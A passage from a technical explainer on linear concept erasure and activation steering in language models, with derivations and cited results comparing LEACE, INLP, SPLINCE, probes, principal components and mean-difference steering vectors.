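An affine map therefore erases a concept exactly when its matrix P sends every column of Cov(h, Z) to zero. For a two-valued concept, this means Pδ = 0. Mean projection satisfies this condition by construction, but one round of INLP satisfies it only if its classifier's weights are parallel to δ. For a concept with k classes, the covariance matrix has rank at most k − 1, so an eraser needs to remove at most k − 1 dimensions.

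The requirement can be much stricter for numerical concepts. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) treats an entire second representation as the concept to erase. If the covariance matrix between the two representations is invertible, only P = 0 sends all its columns to zero, so the edit deletes everything, even if the covariances are small.

### The LEACE formula

The condition Pδ = 0 still leaves many possible edits, including the one that deletes everything. LEACE picks the affine map that satisfies it with the smallest average squared change, E‖h' − h‖². The solution is

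h' = h − W⁺QW(h − μ), where W = (Σ^{1/2})⁺.

Here Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of W Cov(h, Z). The sign ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix along the directions in which the data vary and returns zero along the rest. (Singh and colleagues' restatement of the formula has Σ^{1/2} in place of its inverse, which would exaggerate the differences in variance instead of removing them.) The edit has three steps:

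1. Whiten: subtract the overall average and multiply by W, so that the activations have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations.
2. Project: find the component that lies along the whitened covariance with the concept. For two classes, this is the direction Wδ.
3. Unwhiten: convert that component back to the original coordinates with W⁺, and subtract it from h.

After whitening, orthogonal directions are uncorrelated. The components orthogonal to Wδ are also uncorrelated with the concept, and they can't help to linearly predict the component that the edit deletes. Unwhitening them therefore gives the best linear reconstruction of the original activation from information uncorrelated with the concept. This is true for each coordinate separately, so the same edit is optimal however one weights the coordinates when measuring the change.

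For two classes the formula becomes much simpler. The projection onto the single direction Wδ is

Q = Wδ δᵀW / (δᵀW²δ).

Since W² = Σ⁺ and W⁺Wδ = δ, substituting Q gives

h' = h − δ · δᵀΣ⁺(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁺δ).

The fraction measures how much of the concept is in this activation, and the edit subtracts δ times that number. The edit therefore moves the activation along δ but measures the concept along Σ⁺δ. When the covariances are invertible, Σ⁺δ is parallel to the Fisher direction, Σ_W⁻¹δ. This is because the overall covariance is Σ = Σ_W + p(1 − p)δδᵀ, and applying it to Σ_W⁻¹δ gives a multiple of δ. Therefore Σ⁻¹δ is a multiple of Σ_W⁻¹δ, and the scale factor cancels in the fraction.

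In the small picture, the overall covariance is Σ = [[3, 1], [1, 1]] and the average is μ = (2, 1), so

Σ⁻¹δ = (1, −1) and h' = (h₂ + 1, h₂).

LEACE replaces each dot's h₁ with the best estimate that h₂ allows. Both averages move to (2, 1), every dot lands on a sloping line, and the average squared change is 2. Mean projection with the same reference point moves each dot to (2, h₂). Its average squared change is larger, at 3, because it doesn't use h₂ to estimate h₁.

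LEACE is generally an oblique projection, but it becomes orthogonal when the two directions coincide, for example when the activations are already white. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that projecting out a steering vector is equivalent to LEACE when the activations are white and have a mean of zero. A variant for users who know the label of each text they edit changes the activations even less than LEACE does.

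Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the biographies. Only LEACE reduced linear gender classifiers to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close but was about 100 times slower. After the LEACE edit, the profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and its gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. Linear guardedness makes a linear classifier's average score equal for men and women overall, but it does not make the classifier equally accurate for men and women within each profession.

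The guarantee also applies only to the texts used to estimate δ and Σ, so a small gap between the averages can remain on new texts. Work by He and colleagues shows that, when the concept has a strong linear signal, the square of this gap in whitened coordinates grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of fitting examples.

The choice of eraser can change conclusions about how a model works. Belrose and colleagues tested BERT's reliance on parts of speech by erasing 18 categories, such as noun and verb, from one layer at a time, a method called amnesic probing. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the categories partly readable, whereas LEACE removed 17. The damage was greatest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, which did little damage before layer 8. The INLP result would suggest that BERT relies on parts of speech in its middle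 layers, but removing hundreds of dimensions could cause the same damage.

### Erasers that keep different things

For a two-valued concept, every projection that deletes δ and no other direction can be written as

h' = h − δ · mᵀ(h − μ), with mᵀδ = 1.

All of these edits move activations along δ. They differ only in the measuring direction m, which determines which part of the activation remains. Mean projection uses δ itself, scaled to satisfy the condition. LEACE uses the m that minimises the average squared change, ‖δ‖² mᵀΣm, under the same condition.

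The smallest edit that erases a concept can do more damage than a larger one. If most of the professors in a dataset are men, the mean differences for "professor" and "male" point in similar directions, and deleting one damages the other. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE (called SPLICE in one version of the paper), which adds a second condition that the edit must leave the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label unchanged. For a two-valued task with mean difference γ, this means mᵀγ = 0. SPLINCE makes the smallest edit that meets both conditions. It is the same as LEACE if δ and γ are orthogonal after whitening.

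If γ = (2, 1) in the small picture, the linear part of LEACE would turn γ into (1, 1). SPLINCE instead sends each dot to (2h₂, h₂), which leaves γ unchanged but makes the average squared change 3 instead of 2.

The map has to stretch activations much more as the two directions get closer. With γ = (1, 0.1), the first coordinate would have to be ten times h₂, so any noise in h₂ would grow tenfold. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) derives a general lower bound on this stretching for linear maps. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the direction to keep and the direction to delete, the map has to stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²).

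Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on the last layer of Llama models, with prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had two scores, one for how strongly stereotypes link it to men and one for factual gender, which separates "waiter" from "waitress". For Llama 2 7B, the table shows the factor by which a one-point increase in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she". A factor of 1 means the score had no effect. SAL (spectral attribute removal) is an orthogonal projection, identical to mean projection when the concept has two values.

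| Edit | Stereotype | Factual gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

All three edits removed most of the influence of stereotypes. SPLINCE made the model rely on factual gender more than before, so preserving a covariance did not preserve the behaviour. In Llama 3 8B, by contrast, the factual factor fell from 19.02 to 13.43 with SPLINCE and to 7.68 with LEACE. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in the middle layers, and they have no theory of when it should do better than LEACE.

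They also prove that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions from either output, because an invertible linear map connects the two. The choice of projection does matter when regularisation penalises large weights, or when the rest of the network stays unchanged, as it normally does for edits inside a language model.

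He et al. prove that when a task and a concept are associated, no edit can keep a linear task signal and guard the concept both overall and within each task class. For example, if most professors in the data are men, a score that separates professors from other people will be higher for men on average. Global guardedness requires the averages for men and women to be equal, so men have to score lower than women within at least some professions, which makes gender readable among people with the same job. Their variant, TC-LEACE, removes the differences within each class but leaves the overall difference. Ravfogel et al. had already noticed in 2020 that gender might be unreadable in a whole dataset but readable among nurses, so in their fair classification experiments they trained each INLP classifier on a single, randomly chosen class.

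Another approach separates the concept from the task before erasing it. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) measure interference by erasing one concept with LEACE and recording how much harder another becomes to predict. They then train a transformation that reduces the interference and apply an existing eraser to the result. This raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy by an average of 21.9 points, while about as much of the concept remained readable as before.

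### Concept scrubbing

Erasing a concept at one layer doesn't stop later layers from computing it again from the surrounding text. Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model would not work, because an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones. Scrubbing fits them in order:

1. Record the activations that enter the first layer, and fit LEACE to them.
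2. Apply the edit, and run the layer on the edited activations.
3. Fit LEACE to the input of the next layer, and continue to the last.

INLP is unsuitable for this, since deleting dozens of dimensions at every layer reduces the model's output to gibberish.

They scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models, fitting the erasers on about 4 million tokens that a separate program had tagged. As a control, they deleted as many random directions at each layer as the concept occupied. The table gives the prediction loss of four of the models in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss for predictions based only on how common each token is.

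| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Deleting random directions did almost nothing, so the damage came from deleting the directions that carry part-of-speech information. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on this information, and that SAL alone would have led them to overestimate that reliance. The LEACE figures probably overestimate it too. The scrubbed Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a table of token frequencies, which uses no grammar or other context. Losing part-of-speech information alone can't explain a result that bad, so the edits must also have disrupted other computations.

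Oblique projections can also cause problems when a model applies them many times, because they can lengthen an activation, which an orthogonal projection never does. In early experiments, LEACE made activations at certain layers of some models grow until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues solved this by mixing the LEACE matrix with the SAL matrix whenever LEACE alone would have increased the total variance. The mixture still erases the concept, because both matrices send δ to zero and so does any weighted average of them.

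They also proposed scrubbing a model while it trains, and asked whether the model would get around the constraint by learning to encode the concept nonlinearly. The concept may survive even without nonlinear encoding. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) points out that an eraser fitted once goes out of date, because a network that is still learning can move the concept into directions the eraser does not cover. The paper's method therefore refits LEACE every five passes through the training data.

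## Do the methods arrive at the same direction?

Given the same activations and labels, contrastive activation addition and LEACE edit along exactly the same line. Probes and principal components usually give a different direction, whose angle to that line depends on how the activations vary within each group.

### The mean difference and the covariance

Contrastive activation addition adds δ, while LEACE deletes the directions in Cov(h, Z), the covariance between the activations and the concept label. For a two-valued concept, as the LEACE theorem showed, this covariance is p(1 − p)δ, where p is the share of texts with the concept. Since p(1 − p), the variance of Z, is positive, the covariance points in the same direction as δ and differs only in length. A post by EleutherAI, a research group whose members helped to develop LEACE, proves the same identity for concepts with several classes.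 Each class's column in the covariance matrix is then a multiple of the difference between that class's average activation and the average over all other texts. LEACE deletes the whole space that these columns span, which includes any steering vector made by subtracting one class's average from another's.

Only the edit directions coincide, since LEACE measures the concept along the Fisher direction.

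In practice, researchers rarely apply the two methods to the same data. Panickssery and colleagues took activations at the letter of a multiple-choice answer, whereas Belrose and colleagues fitted erasers to representations of whole biographies or to every token of ordinary text. These choices change δ. The way researchers pair the texts does not affect δ, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also notes.

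### When a probe matches δ

A probe's weights tend towards the Fisher direction, Σ_W⁻¹δ. For this to be a multiple of δ, we need Σ_W⁻¹δ = cδ for some number c, and multiplying both sides by Σ_W gives

Σ_W δ = δ/c.

So δ must be an eigenvector of Σ_W, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. In two dimensions, this means the line between the two averages must run along the long or short axis of the ellipses. It doesn't in the two-dimensional example, because Σ_W δ = (4, 2) is not a multiple of δ = (2, 0).

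The angle between the Fisher direction and δ is always below 90 degrees, because δᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ is positive, but it can get closer to 90 when the variance is more uneven. If the variance in the most variable direction is κ times that in the least variable one, the cosine of the angle is at least 2√κ/(κ + 1). With κ = 10,000, this bound is 0.02. The variance in language models is very uneven. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 8,192-dimensional activations had fewer than 100 effective dimensions. The best linear classifier could therefore be a probe that is almost perpendicular to δ.

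A trained probe may stop well short of the Fisher direction. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) shows that the first step of gradient descent points close to δ if the weights start near zero. With balanced groups and weights of exactly zero, the first step is parallel to δ, and later steps turn the weights away from it. A penalty on large weights also keeps a probe near δ. Adding a penalty λ to the Fisher formula gives (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ, which turns towards δ as λ grows. The direction a probe finds therefore depends on its training settings.

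### When a principal component matches δ

Representation engineering's direction depends on how researchers form the pairs and on whether PCA subtracts the mean of the differences.

Take labelled pairs first, with one text from each group. Each difference is δ + ε, where ε has mean zero and covariance C. If the signs alternate, so that centring removes nothing, PCA finds the top eigenvector of C + δδᵀ. Multiplying this matrix by δ gives

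(C + δδᵀ)δ = Cδ + ‖δ‖²δ,

so δ is an eigenvector of the sum exactly when it is an eigenvector of C. It must also be the top one, which requires the variance of ε along δ, plus ‖δ‖², to exceed the variance along every other eigenvector. If the partners are independent draws from the two groups, C is 2Σ_W. Carefully matched pairs make C smaller, because whatever the two texts share cancels out.

With random pairs, the covariance of the differences is 2Σ. For balanced groups this equals 2Σ_W + ½δδᵀ, so the concept term δδᵀ has half the weight it has with labelled pairs. This is because half of all random pairs contain two texts from the same group, and their differences carry no information about the concept. If only a tenth of the texts have the concept, the weight of δδᵀ falls from 0.5 to 0.18.

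Centring labelled differences without alternating their signs subtracts their mean, δ, so the first principal component matches δ only if the differences vary most in that direction. Im and Li give the extreme case, where every positive activation equals its partner plus the same vector v*. The average difference is then v*, but the centred differences are all zero, so the first principal component is undefined. This objection is fair only when the signs aren't alternated. The full procedure of Zou and colleagues alternates them, so the differences would be +v* and −v*, and PCA would recover v* exactly.

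The table compares the methods, using λ for the variance of Σ_W along δ. It assumes balanced groups and independent partners, and it leaves out the rescaling of the differences. The last column gives the angle from δ in the small picture.

| Direction | Matches δ when | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | always | 0° |
| Fisher direction | δ is an eigenvector of Σ_W | 45° |
| PCA, labelled pairs, alternating signs | it is, and λ + ½‖δ‖² exceeds every other eigenvalue | 17° |
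| PCA, random pairs | it is, and λ + ¼‖δ‖² exceeds every other eigenvalue | 22.5° |
| PCA, labelled pairs, centred | it is, and λ is already the largest eigenvalue | 32° |

Principal components err towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, while probes err away from them because they treat that variation as noise. In the small picture, the two directions lie on opposite sides of δ, and the Fisher direction is 67.5 degrees from the random-pair component.

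Im and Li used pairs of multiple-choice answers, as Panickssery and colleagues had, and found that the centred PCA vector for corrigibility was nearly perpendicular to the direction along which the two groups of activations differed. The answer letters may explain this. If g is the difference that "A" rather than "B" makes to an activation, each pair's difference is roughly δ + g or δ − g, depending on which letter is the positive answer. Centring removes δ, which all the pairs share, and leaves ±g, so PCA finds the direction that separates the letters. Alternating the signs of the differences would help only if δ were longer than g. Im and Li also tried PCA on the activations themselves, and its steering scores were within half a point of the centred version's on all seven behaviours. Perhaps both versions found the letter direction, or neither vector had much effect.

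Researchers also use the same name for different directions. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) compute linear artificial tomography from randomly paired activations, as Zou and colleagues did by default. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, computes it from pairs with one member in each class. Im and Li use "RepE" for PCA on labelled differences. A poor result for representation engineering in one of these comparisons therefore may not apply to the version in another.

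### The worst-case argument for δ

Im and Li prove that δ is the best fixed vector for moving negative activations onto their positive partners, measured by average squared distance. This follows because an average minimises squared error. This measure weights all directions in activation space equally, but the rest of the model may respond strongly to some and hardly at all to others.

Nora Belrose's 2023 post for EleutherAI, *Diff-in-means concept editing is worst-case optimal*, supposes that a later part of the model computes a linear score, βᵀh + α, from the activation h, with unknown β. Adding a vector u of length 1 to h changes the score by uᵀβ, and the aim is to find the u with the best worst case over the possible values of β. The only assumption is that the score predicts the researcher's label better than a constant guess does, under a convex loss that never penalises a higher score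 for a text with the concept or a lower score for a text without it. The label may even be slightly wrong, for example because the people who labelled statements as true shared a misconception.

The proof first shows that every useful β satisfies βᵀδ > 0. Suppose instead that βᵀδ ≤ 0. Then texts with the concept have an average score no higher than texts without it. As in the proof of the LEACE theorem, replacing every score with its group's average can't increase the loss. Moving both averages to the overall average can't increase it either, because this never lowers the scores of texts with the concept or raises the scores of texts without it. Every text then has the same score, so the original scores were no better than a constant guess.

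Conversely, any β with βᵀδ > 0 becomes useful after suitable rescaling and choice of α. Steering along δ is therefore the only choice that never lowers a useful score, because for any u pointing in another direction, some useful β has βᵀu < 0. In the two-dimensional example, the score h₁ + 2h₂ is useful because it is 2 points higher on average for texts with the concept. Steering along the Fisher direction, (1, −1), lowers this score by 1, while steering along (1, 0) raises it by 1.

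Although δ is worst-case optimal, the theorem guarantees only that adding it never pushes a useful linear score the wrong way. It doesn't guarantee a minimum effect. Because the loss is convex, a blend of any useful score with the best constant guess still beats the constant, however little of the original score remains. Useful scores can therefore have arbitrarily small weights, so the effect of adding δ can be arbitrarily close to zero. For every other direction, the worst case is negative. If we knew β, the best choice for u would be β itself, so a probe's weights would steer better than δ if the model relied on those same weights.

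*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) provides a rough check on the sign. The experiments steered Llama-3.1-8B while it read a transcript and measured the change in its yes-or-no judgement of whether the transcript was deceptive, on a scale where 1 is the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. On one set of 54 examples, adding the mean difference at double strength moved the judgement by +0.05, and subtracting it moved the judgement by −0.06. With logistic regression weights, adding moved it by −0.09 and subtracting by +0.09. These effects are small, but the theorem allows this kind of reversal for probe weights and rules it out for δ.

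For sycophancy, however, adding the mean difference itself at normal strength moved the model's judgement in the wrong direction, by −0.53 on familiar kinds of question and by −0.92 on arithmetic, and made its generated answers much less coherent. Either the later layers did not respond linearly to an edit of that size, or they did not use a score that predicts the label, and the theorem does not cover either case.

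### Measured similarities

Researchers usually compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, the standard deviation is about 0.016, so even a cosine of 0.1 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

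In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) compared steering vectors from contrastive activation addition with vectors made in several other ways, all for Gemma 2 9B. Each contrastive vector was the activation for a prompt about one concept minus the average activation for 152 neutral words. They also finetuned the model to report when someone had added a contrastive vector to its activations, then tested whether it detected the other kinds of vector when scaled to the same length.

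| Construction | Cosine with mean difference | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.94 | 96% |
| Difference of k-means cluster centres | 0.91 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Support vector machine | 0.80 | 89% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

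The order broadly fits the theory. Linear discriminant analysis computes the Fisher direction explicitly, and the direction it finds is far from δ. Logistic regression stays much closer. Ridge regression would also give the Fisher direction without its penalty on large weights, but the penalty draws the direction towards δ. A small sample could also contribute to the low figure for discriminant analysis, since a few hundred texts can't determine a covariance matrix with thousands of rows.

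Even the same formula can give unrelated directions when the texts change. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. They made four kinds of steering vector to get the models to mention the cue in their written reasoning. Two were mean differences. The contrastive version compared the model's own reasoning with and without a mention of the cue, and the synthetic version used templated text instead. The other two were trained by gradient descent to make the model likely to produce a chosen text, which either mentioned the specific cue or only expressed a resolve to consider any hints.

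The table gives the cosines for the professor cue on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. All vectors for a given model come from the same layer.

| Model | Contrastive and synthetic | The two optimised vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | −0.01 | 0.23 |

The two mean differences were similar in one model, weakly related in another and unrelated in the third. Both contrast reasoning that mentions the cue with reasoning that doesn't. But templates also differ from a model's own writing in many other ways, and δ includes all of those differences. Synthetic vectors for different cues were much more similar to each other, with average cosines of 0.71 to 0.88 at a middle layer, though some of that similarity may come from the shared templates.

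The optimised vectors were nearly perpendicular to both mean differences, with cosines no larger than 0.04 in absolute value. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, all four methods increased the share of Gemma-3 12B's reasoning that mentioned the cue by 24 to 28 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour doesn't require a shared direction. They are probably right, but this comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because they measured the cosines on GPQA and the large effects on MMLU. On GPQA, the contrastive vector raised mentions by only 6 points, with a margin of error of 9, and nearly perpendicular vectors can easily have similar effects when those effects are close to zero.

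A better example comes from their transfer tests, where a contrastive vector made from the reasoning puzzles in BBH also worked on MMLU, although its cosine with the MMLU vector was only 0.04. But the two vectors are from layers 3 and 10, and the layers in between could transform the earlier vector into something closer to the later one.

### A cosine weighted by the data

Bajwa and Poesio also computed cosines between probe directions, for two estimators and several ways of combining tokens. They interpret values well below 1 as evidence that the directions differ. Their steering results show that the mean difference and the logistic regression weights point in different directions. They scaled both vectors to cover the same gap between the groups, so parallel directions would have produced identical edits.

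Two different directions can still measure almost the same thing, however. If activations hardly vary in some dimension, a probe can put a large weight on it without noticeably changing any score. The weight lowers the cosine all the same. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, therefore weight the comparison by the covariance of the data:

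uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv).

The covariance between the scores uᵀh and vᵀh is uᵀΣv, so the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two scores across texts. In the small picture, δ and the Fisher direction have an ordinary cosine of 0.71 and a weighted cosine of 0.82.

Ying and colleagues tested this on 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. They trained a probe on one dataset and applied it to another, measuring how often it scored a random positive example above a random negative one. They then compared the probe's direction with that of a probe trained on the second dataset. The weighted cosine accounted for at least 93% of the variation in performance in every setting, while the ordinary cosine accounted for 6% to 72%. When they used the mean difference as the reference direction instead of a probe trained on the second dataset, the weighted cosine's figure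 for truthfulness fell from 98% to 79%. So dimensions with little variance do not fully explain the gap between probes and mean differences.

The weighted cosine compares directions used for measurement. The ordinary cosine is more relevant for an additive edit, because the edit shifts every dimension by a fixed amount, whether or not the data normally vary in that dimension, and later layers may respond to the shift.

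### Can behaviour identify a direction?

If different vectors can have the same effect, a successful steering experiment doesn't show which direction the model itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this into a formal argument. For a small edit, the model's output scores for the next token change by approximately αJv, where the Jacobian J records how each output score responds to each number in the activation. Suppose that some vector v₀ has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

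J(v + v₀) = Jv,

and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. Any multiple of v₀ works too, which gives infinitely many vectors with different directions and the same effect.

The algebra is correct, but its importance depends on how many such v₀ exist. J has tens of thousands of rows and only a few thousand columns, so there may be no direction with exactly zero effect. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a v₀ that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

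Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. For each trait they took the mean difference over 50 pairs of prompts, added a random perpendicular vector of length 1, and used separate classifiers to score the steered text. On average the extra vector changed the trait scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. The cosines between the mean difference and a first principal component ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and the trait scores for the two differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

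Several details weaken this evidence. The comparison between mean differences and principal components doesn't include how far either vector moved the scores from those of the unsteered model. In the most striking case, two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 gave similar results for sentiment in Llama. That could mean that many directions control sentiment, but the results would also be similar if neither vector had much effect. The estimate of how many directions are inert counts those in which activations vary little, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown these to be the same as the directions that have no effect on the output. They also used 200 prompts, and 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions, so most of the space would look inert in any model.

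Their own measurements of the output scores suggest that few random directions are inert. When the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector v, it changed the scores 54% to 105% as much as steering did. They emphasise that this change was smaller than the difference between steering with v and steering with an unrelated random vector of the same length, but geometry predicts that. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart, so if the output responded equally to all directions, the ratio of the change to the difference would be about 0.71. The measured ratio was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and lower in Llama, at 0.47 to 0.68.

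Equal scores on one trait are weak evidence that two methods found the same direction. A classifier that scores formality ignores most of what changes in a text, so two vectors can produce equal formality scores while affecting the output differently.

### How close is close enough?

Two vectors can have a high cosine similarity and still differ substantially. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.80, their difference is 63% as long as either vector. This may not matter much for steering if the model responds mainly to the component they share.

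Erasure requires a much closer match between directions than steering does, so two directions can be nearly interchangeable as steering vectors even when only one of them erases the concept. As the discussion of INLP showed, projecting out a direction at an angle θ to δ leaves a gap of ‖δ‖ sin θ between the group averages. A cosine of 0.86, like that between logistic regression and the mean difference in Gemma, leaves about half of the original gap. Even a cosine of 0.99 leaves 14% of it, and if the activations vary little in the remaining direction, a new probe could still separate the groups well. A single orthogonal projection gives linear guardedness only if the cosine is exactly 1 or −1.

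A low cosine is harder to interpret because it may come from different estimators, different texts, or weights on dimensions that barely vary. The two mean differences in Qwen-3.5 9B had a cosine of −0.01 even though the same method produced both, while contrastive activation addition and LEACE have a cosine of 1 whenever they use the same data. A fair comparison of two methods therefore has to use the same texts, token positions and layer for both. Even then, a cosine of 1 shows only that the methods share a direction, which one may add and the other project out.

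## Is adding a direction the same operation as projecting it out?

Adding a direction shifts every activation by the same vector, while projecting it out removes each activation's own component along that direction. So only projection can erase a concept, even when both edits use the same direction.

### One formula for every edit

Nearly all steering and erasure edits have the form

h' = h + w·a(h).

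Here w is the edit direction, and the amount a(h) is a single number that determines how far the edit moves this activation along w. In an additive edit the amount is a constant. In a projective edit it is minus the result of a measurement,

a(h) = −mᵀ(h − h₀),

where m is the measuring direction, scaled so that mᵀw = 1, and h₀ is the reference point. The table uses β for the weights of a probe and γ for the mean difference of the task that SPLINCE preserves. It gives measuring directions without their scale and omits the strength coefficient for representation engineering.

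| Method | Edit direction w | Amount a(h) | Measuring direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | difference between two prompts | constant | none |
| Contrastive activation addition | δ | α | none |
| Inference-time intervention | δ of each head, scaled to length 1 | ασ | none |
| Representation engineering, linear combination | reading vector v | ±1 | none |
| Representation engineering, piecewise | v | sign(vᵀh) | v (sign only) |
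| Representation engineering, projection | v | −vᵀh / ‖v‖² | v |
| INLP, one round | β | −βᵀh / ‖β‖² | β |
| R-LACE, one dimension | learned unit vector u | −uᵀh | u |
| Mean projection | δ | −δᵀh / ‖δ‖² | δ |
| LEACE | δ | −δᵀΣ⁺(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁺δ) | Σ⁺δ |
| SPLINCE | δ | −mᵀ(h − μ) | m, with mᵀγ = 0 |

The contrast vectors of representation engineering don't fit the table, because that method computes a new w for every text.

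*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* splits an activation into its component along a direction v and everything else. An additive edit changes that component by a fixed amount, while a projection sets it to a fixed value. Adding αv twice therefore moves the activation twice as far as adding it once, but projecting twice gives the same result as projecting once. The order of the edits also matters, because a projection along v removes any multiple of v added earlier but doesn't affect one added afterward.

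Adding a direction can give the same result as projecting it out for a single activation, because projection subtracts exactly the amount of the direction that the activation contains. Adding the same multiple of the direction to every activation matches projection across many texts only if they all contain the same amount of it.

### Why addition erases nothing

Let ā₁ be the average amount for texts with the concept and ā₀ the average for texts without it. Averaging the formula over each group and subtracting gives the new gap between the group averages:

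δ' = δ + (ā₁ − ā₀)w.

An additive edit adds the same amount of the direction to every text's activations, so ā₁ = ā₀ and δ' = δ for any direction and strength. The covariance between activations and label, p(1 − p)δ, therefore doesn't change. By the LEACE theorem, the edited activations are linearly guarded only if the original activations already were.

The same is true of accuracy, which the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose a probe gives each text the score b + βᵀh. After the edit, a probe with the same weights and a different intercept gives every text exactly the same score as before:

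(b − αβᵀv) + βᵀ(h + αv) = b + βᵀh.

Every linear classifier on the original activations has an exact equivalent on the edited ones, so a retrained probe is as accurate as the original. Subtracting αv undoes the edit completely, so a nonlinear classifier that does this first also works as before.

In a projective edit the average amounts differ by −mᵀδ, so

δ' = δ − (mᵀδ)w.

The remaining gap is zero exactly when w is parallel to δ and m is scaled correctly, as in mean projection and LEACE. INLP moves activations along the probe's weights instead, so one round usually leaves part of the gap. All of these projections are irreversible because two activations that differ by a multiple of w end up at the same point.

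To erase a concept, an edit must depend on h and the projection must be complete. If we multiply the measured amount by λ, an edit along δ leaves a gap of (1 − λ)δ. At λ = 0.99 only a hundredth of the gap remains, but the map is still invertible, so a probe with large enough weights recovers its full accuracy, though a penalty on large weights would make this harder. At λ = 2 the gap becomes −δ. *MidSteer* calls this edit a concept switch because, for an orthogonal projection, it reflects each activation to the other side, replacing the concept with its opposite. Doubling the amount that LEACE subtracts gives the smallest affine edit that reverses the covariance with the label. Reflections are also invertible, and only λ = 1 erases the concept.

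Addition also moves the overall average from μ to μ + αv, while LEACE leaves it unchanged because the amounts it subtracts are measured from μ and so average to zero.

The two operations also affect other concepts differently. When two concepts have directions with cosine ρ, *Hidden not Deleted* calculates that removing one by orthogonal projection leaves 1 − ρ² of the squared length of the other, or 36% at a cosine of 0.8. Adding α times the first direction, scaled to length 1, raises every text's component along the second by αρ, so the differences between texts do not change.

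### The edits worked through on one activation

Suppose that half the texts have the concept and their activations average (1, 0.5), while the other half average (−1, −0.5). Within each group, let the two numbers be uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1. Then

δ = (2, 1) and Σ_W⁻¹δ = (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1).

The Fisher direction is parallel to (1, 2), and its cosine with δ is 0.8. The overall average is (0, 0), so projecting relative to the origin or to the average gives the same result here.

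Now take a text with the activation h = (3, 1) and apply four edits:

- **Subtracting δ:** (3, 1) − (2, 1) = (1, 0).
- **Orthogonal projection along δ:** the amount is δᵀh / ‖δ‖² = 7/5 = 1.4, and (3, 1) − 1.4 × (2, 1) = (0.2, −0.4).
- **LEACE:** measuring along (1, 2) gives 5 for h and 4 for δ, so the amount is 5/4 = 1.25, and (3, 1) − 1.25 × (2, 1) = (0.5, −0.25).
- **One round of INLP with the Fisher direction:** the amount is 5/5 = 1, and (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1).

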